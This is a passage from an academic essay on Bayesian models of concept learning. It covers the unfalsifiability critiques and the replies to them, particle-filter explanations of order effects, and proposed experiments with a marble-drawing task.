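Even a clear result on new numbers would leave a more general objection, that researchers can adjust a Bayesian model until it fits. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that theorists can change the prior, the likelihood and the penalties for error in so many ways that their models are unfalsifiable, and that these models rarely predict behaviour better than simpler ones. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, object to explaining behaviour as optimal inference with little attention to psychological mechanisms or the environments people face.

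A theorist can easily fit almost any single answer by adjusting the prior. In the marble example, after two reds and four blues, the evidence favours bag B by 16 to 1. If a person gives B only a 50 per cent chance, the theorist can suppose that they started with odds of 16 to 1 for bag A.

Order effects are the exception, because no prior over fixed rules makes exact updating depend on the order of independent examples. Approximation restores the flexibility, since a researcher who uses a language-model-guided sampler chooses the number of particles (cut from 70 to 20 to represent a memory load), the number of proposals, the prompt and the language model. The prior also differs between tasks, penalising long rules far more heavily for numbers than for lists.

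In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget (2012) reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe what Bayesian modellers are trying to do and don't compare the approach with specific alternatives. They argue that Bayesian inference is a framework for building models, and that experiments can refute a particular model, while researchers judge the framework by its usefulness. They add that few researchers claim people are optimal. In *The Imaginary Fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) similarly reply to Jones and Love that few Bayesian researchers hold the extreme view under attack. Bowers and Davis respond to Griffiths and colleagues that many researchers do appear to make claims about optimality and about how the mind computes.

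Piriyakulkij and colleagues state that their model commits them to claims about both mental representations and mental algorithms, so they cannot defend it as describing only the problem people face and not how people solve it. In this respect the model meets Jones and Love's demand for a mechanism. The number of particles in the model is therefore also a claim about people.

Ellis partly defends the language-model approach. Choosing a language model and a prompt adds freedom, but the researcher no longer has to design a formal language for each task, which was a large source of freedom in older models. This is a fair point about the range of rules a model can represent, but it doesn't apply to the number of particles, which controls how much the sampler depends on order.

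### Experiments that could decide

The rival explanations make different predictions about what would happen if an experimenter changed the number game in three ways.

| Explanation of the order effect | Participants watch the examples being shuffled | Participants give predictions only at the end | Participants then learn a new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few particles | no change | no change | no carry-over |
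| Order thought to carry information | disappears | no change | no carry-over |
| Learned attention | no change | no change | habits of attention carry over |
| Commitment to a stated guess | no change | shrinks | no carry-over |

If the effect survived the first two changes and nothing carried over to the new concept, the best remaining explanation would be that learners consider too few hypotheses. A mixture of causes is more likely, and these experiments would show how much each one contributes.

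An experimenter could also test a prediction that a particle filter makes and its rivals do not. The digging-in effect that Maina-Kilaas and Levy derive for sentences should have a counterpart in concept learning. Suppose both bags also contain the same number of green marbles, and the learner draws three greens after the two reds. The greens are no evidence about which bag it is, but if the learner draws ten new particles after each marble, the probability that no particle represents bag B rises from 55 to 78 per cent. Fewer people will then change their minds when blue marbles follow.

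Green marbles don't change the beliefs of an exact learner who thinks the bag is fixed. If the learner thinks the bag may change, their credence in bag A falls from 92 to 71 per cent while the green marbles are drawn, so they are easier to persuade. People would have to wait until the end to make a prediction, because saying "bag A" after every green marble could strengthen their commitment to it. A researcher could also use the size of the effect to work out how many particles to use when modelling the same people in the number game.
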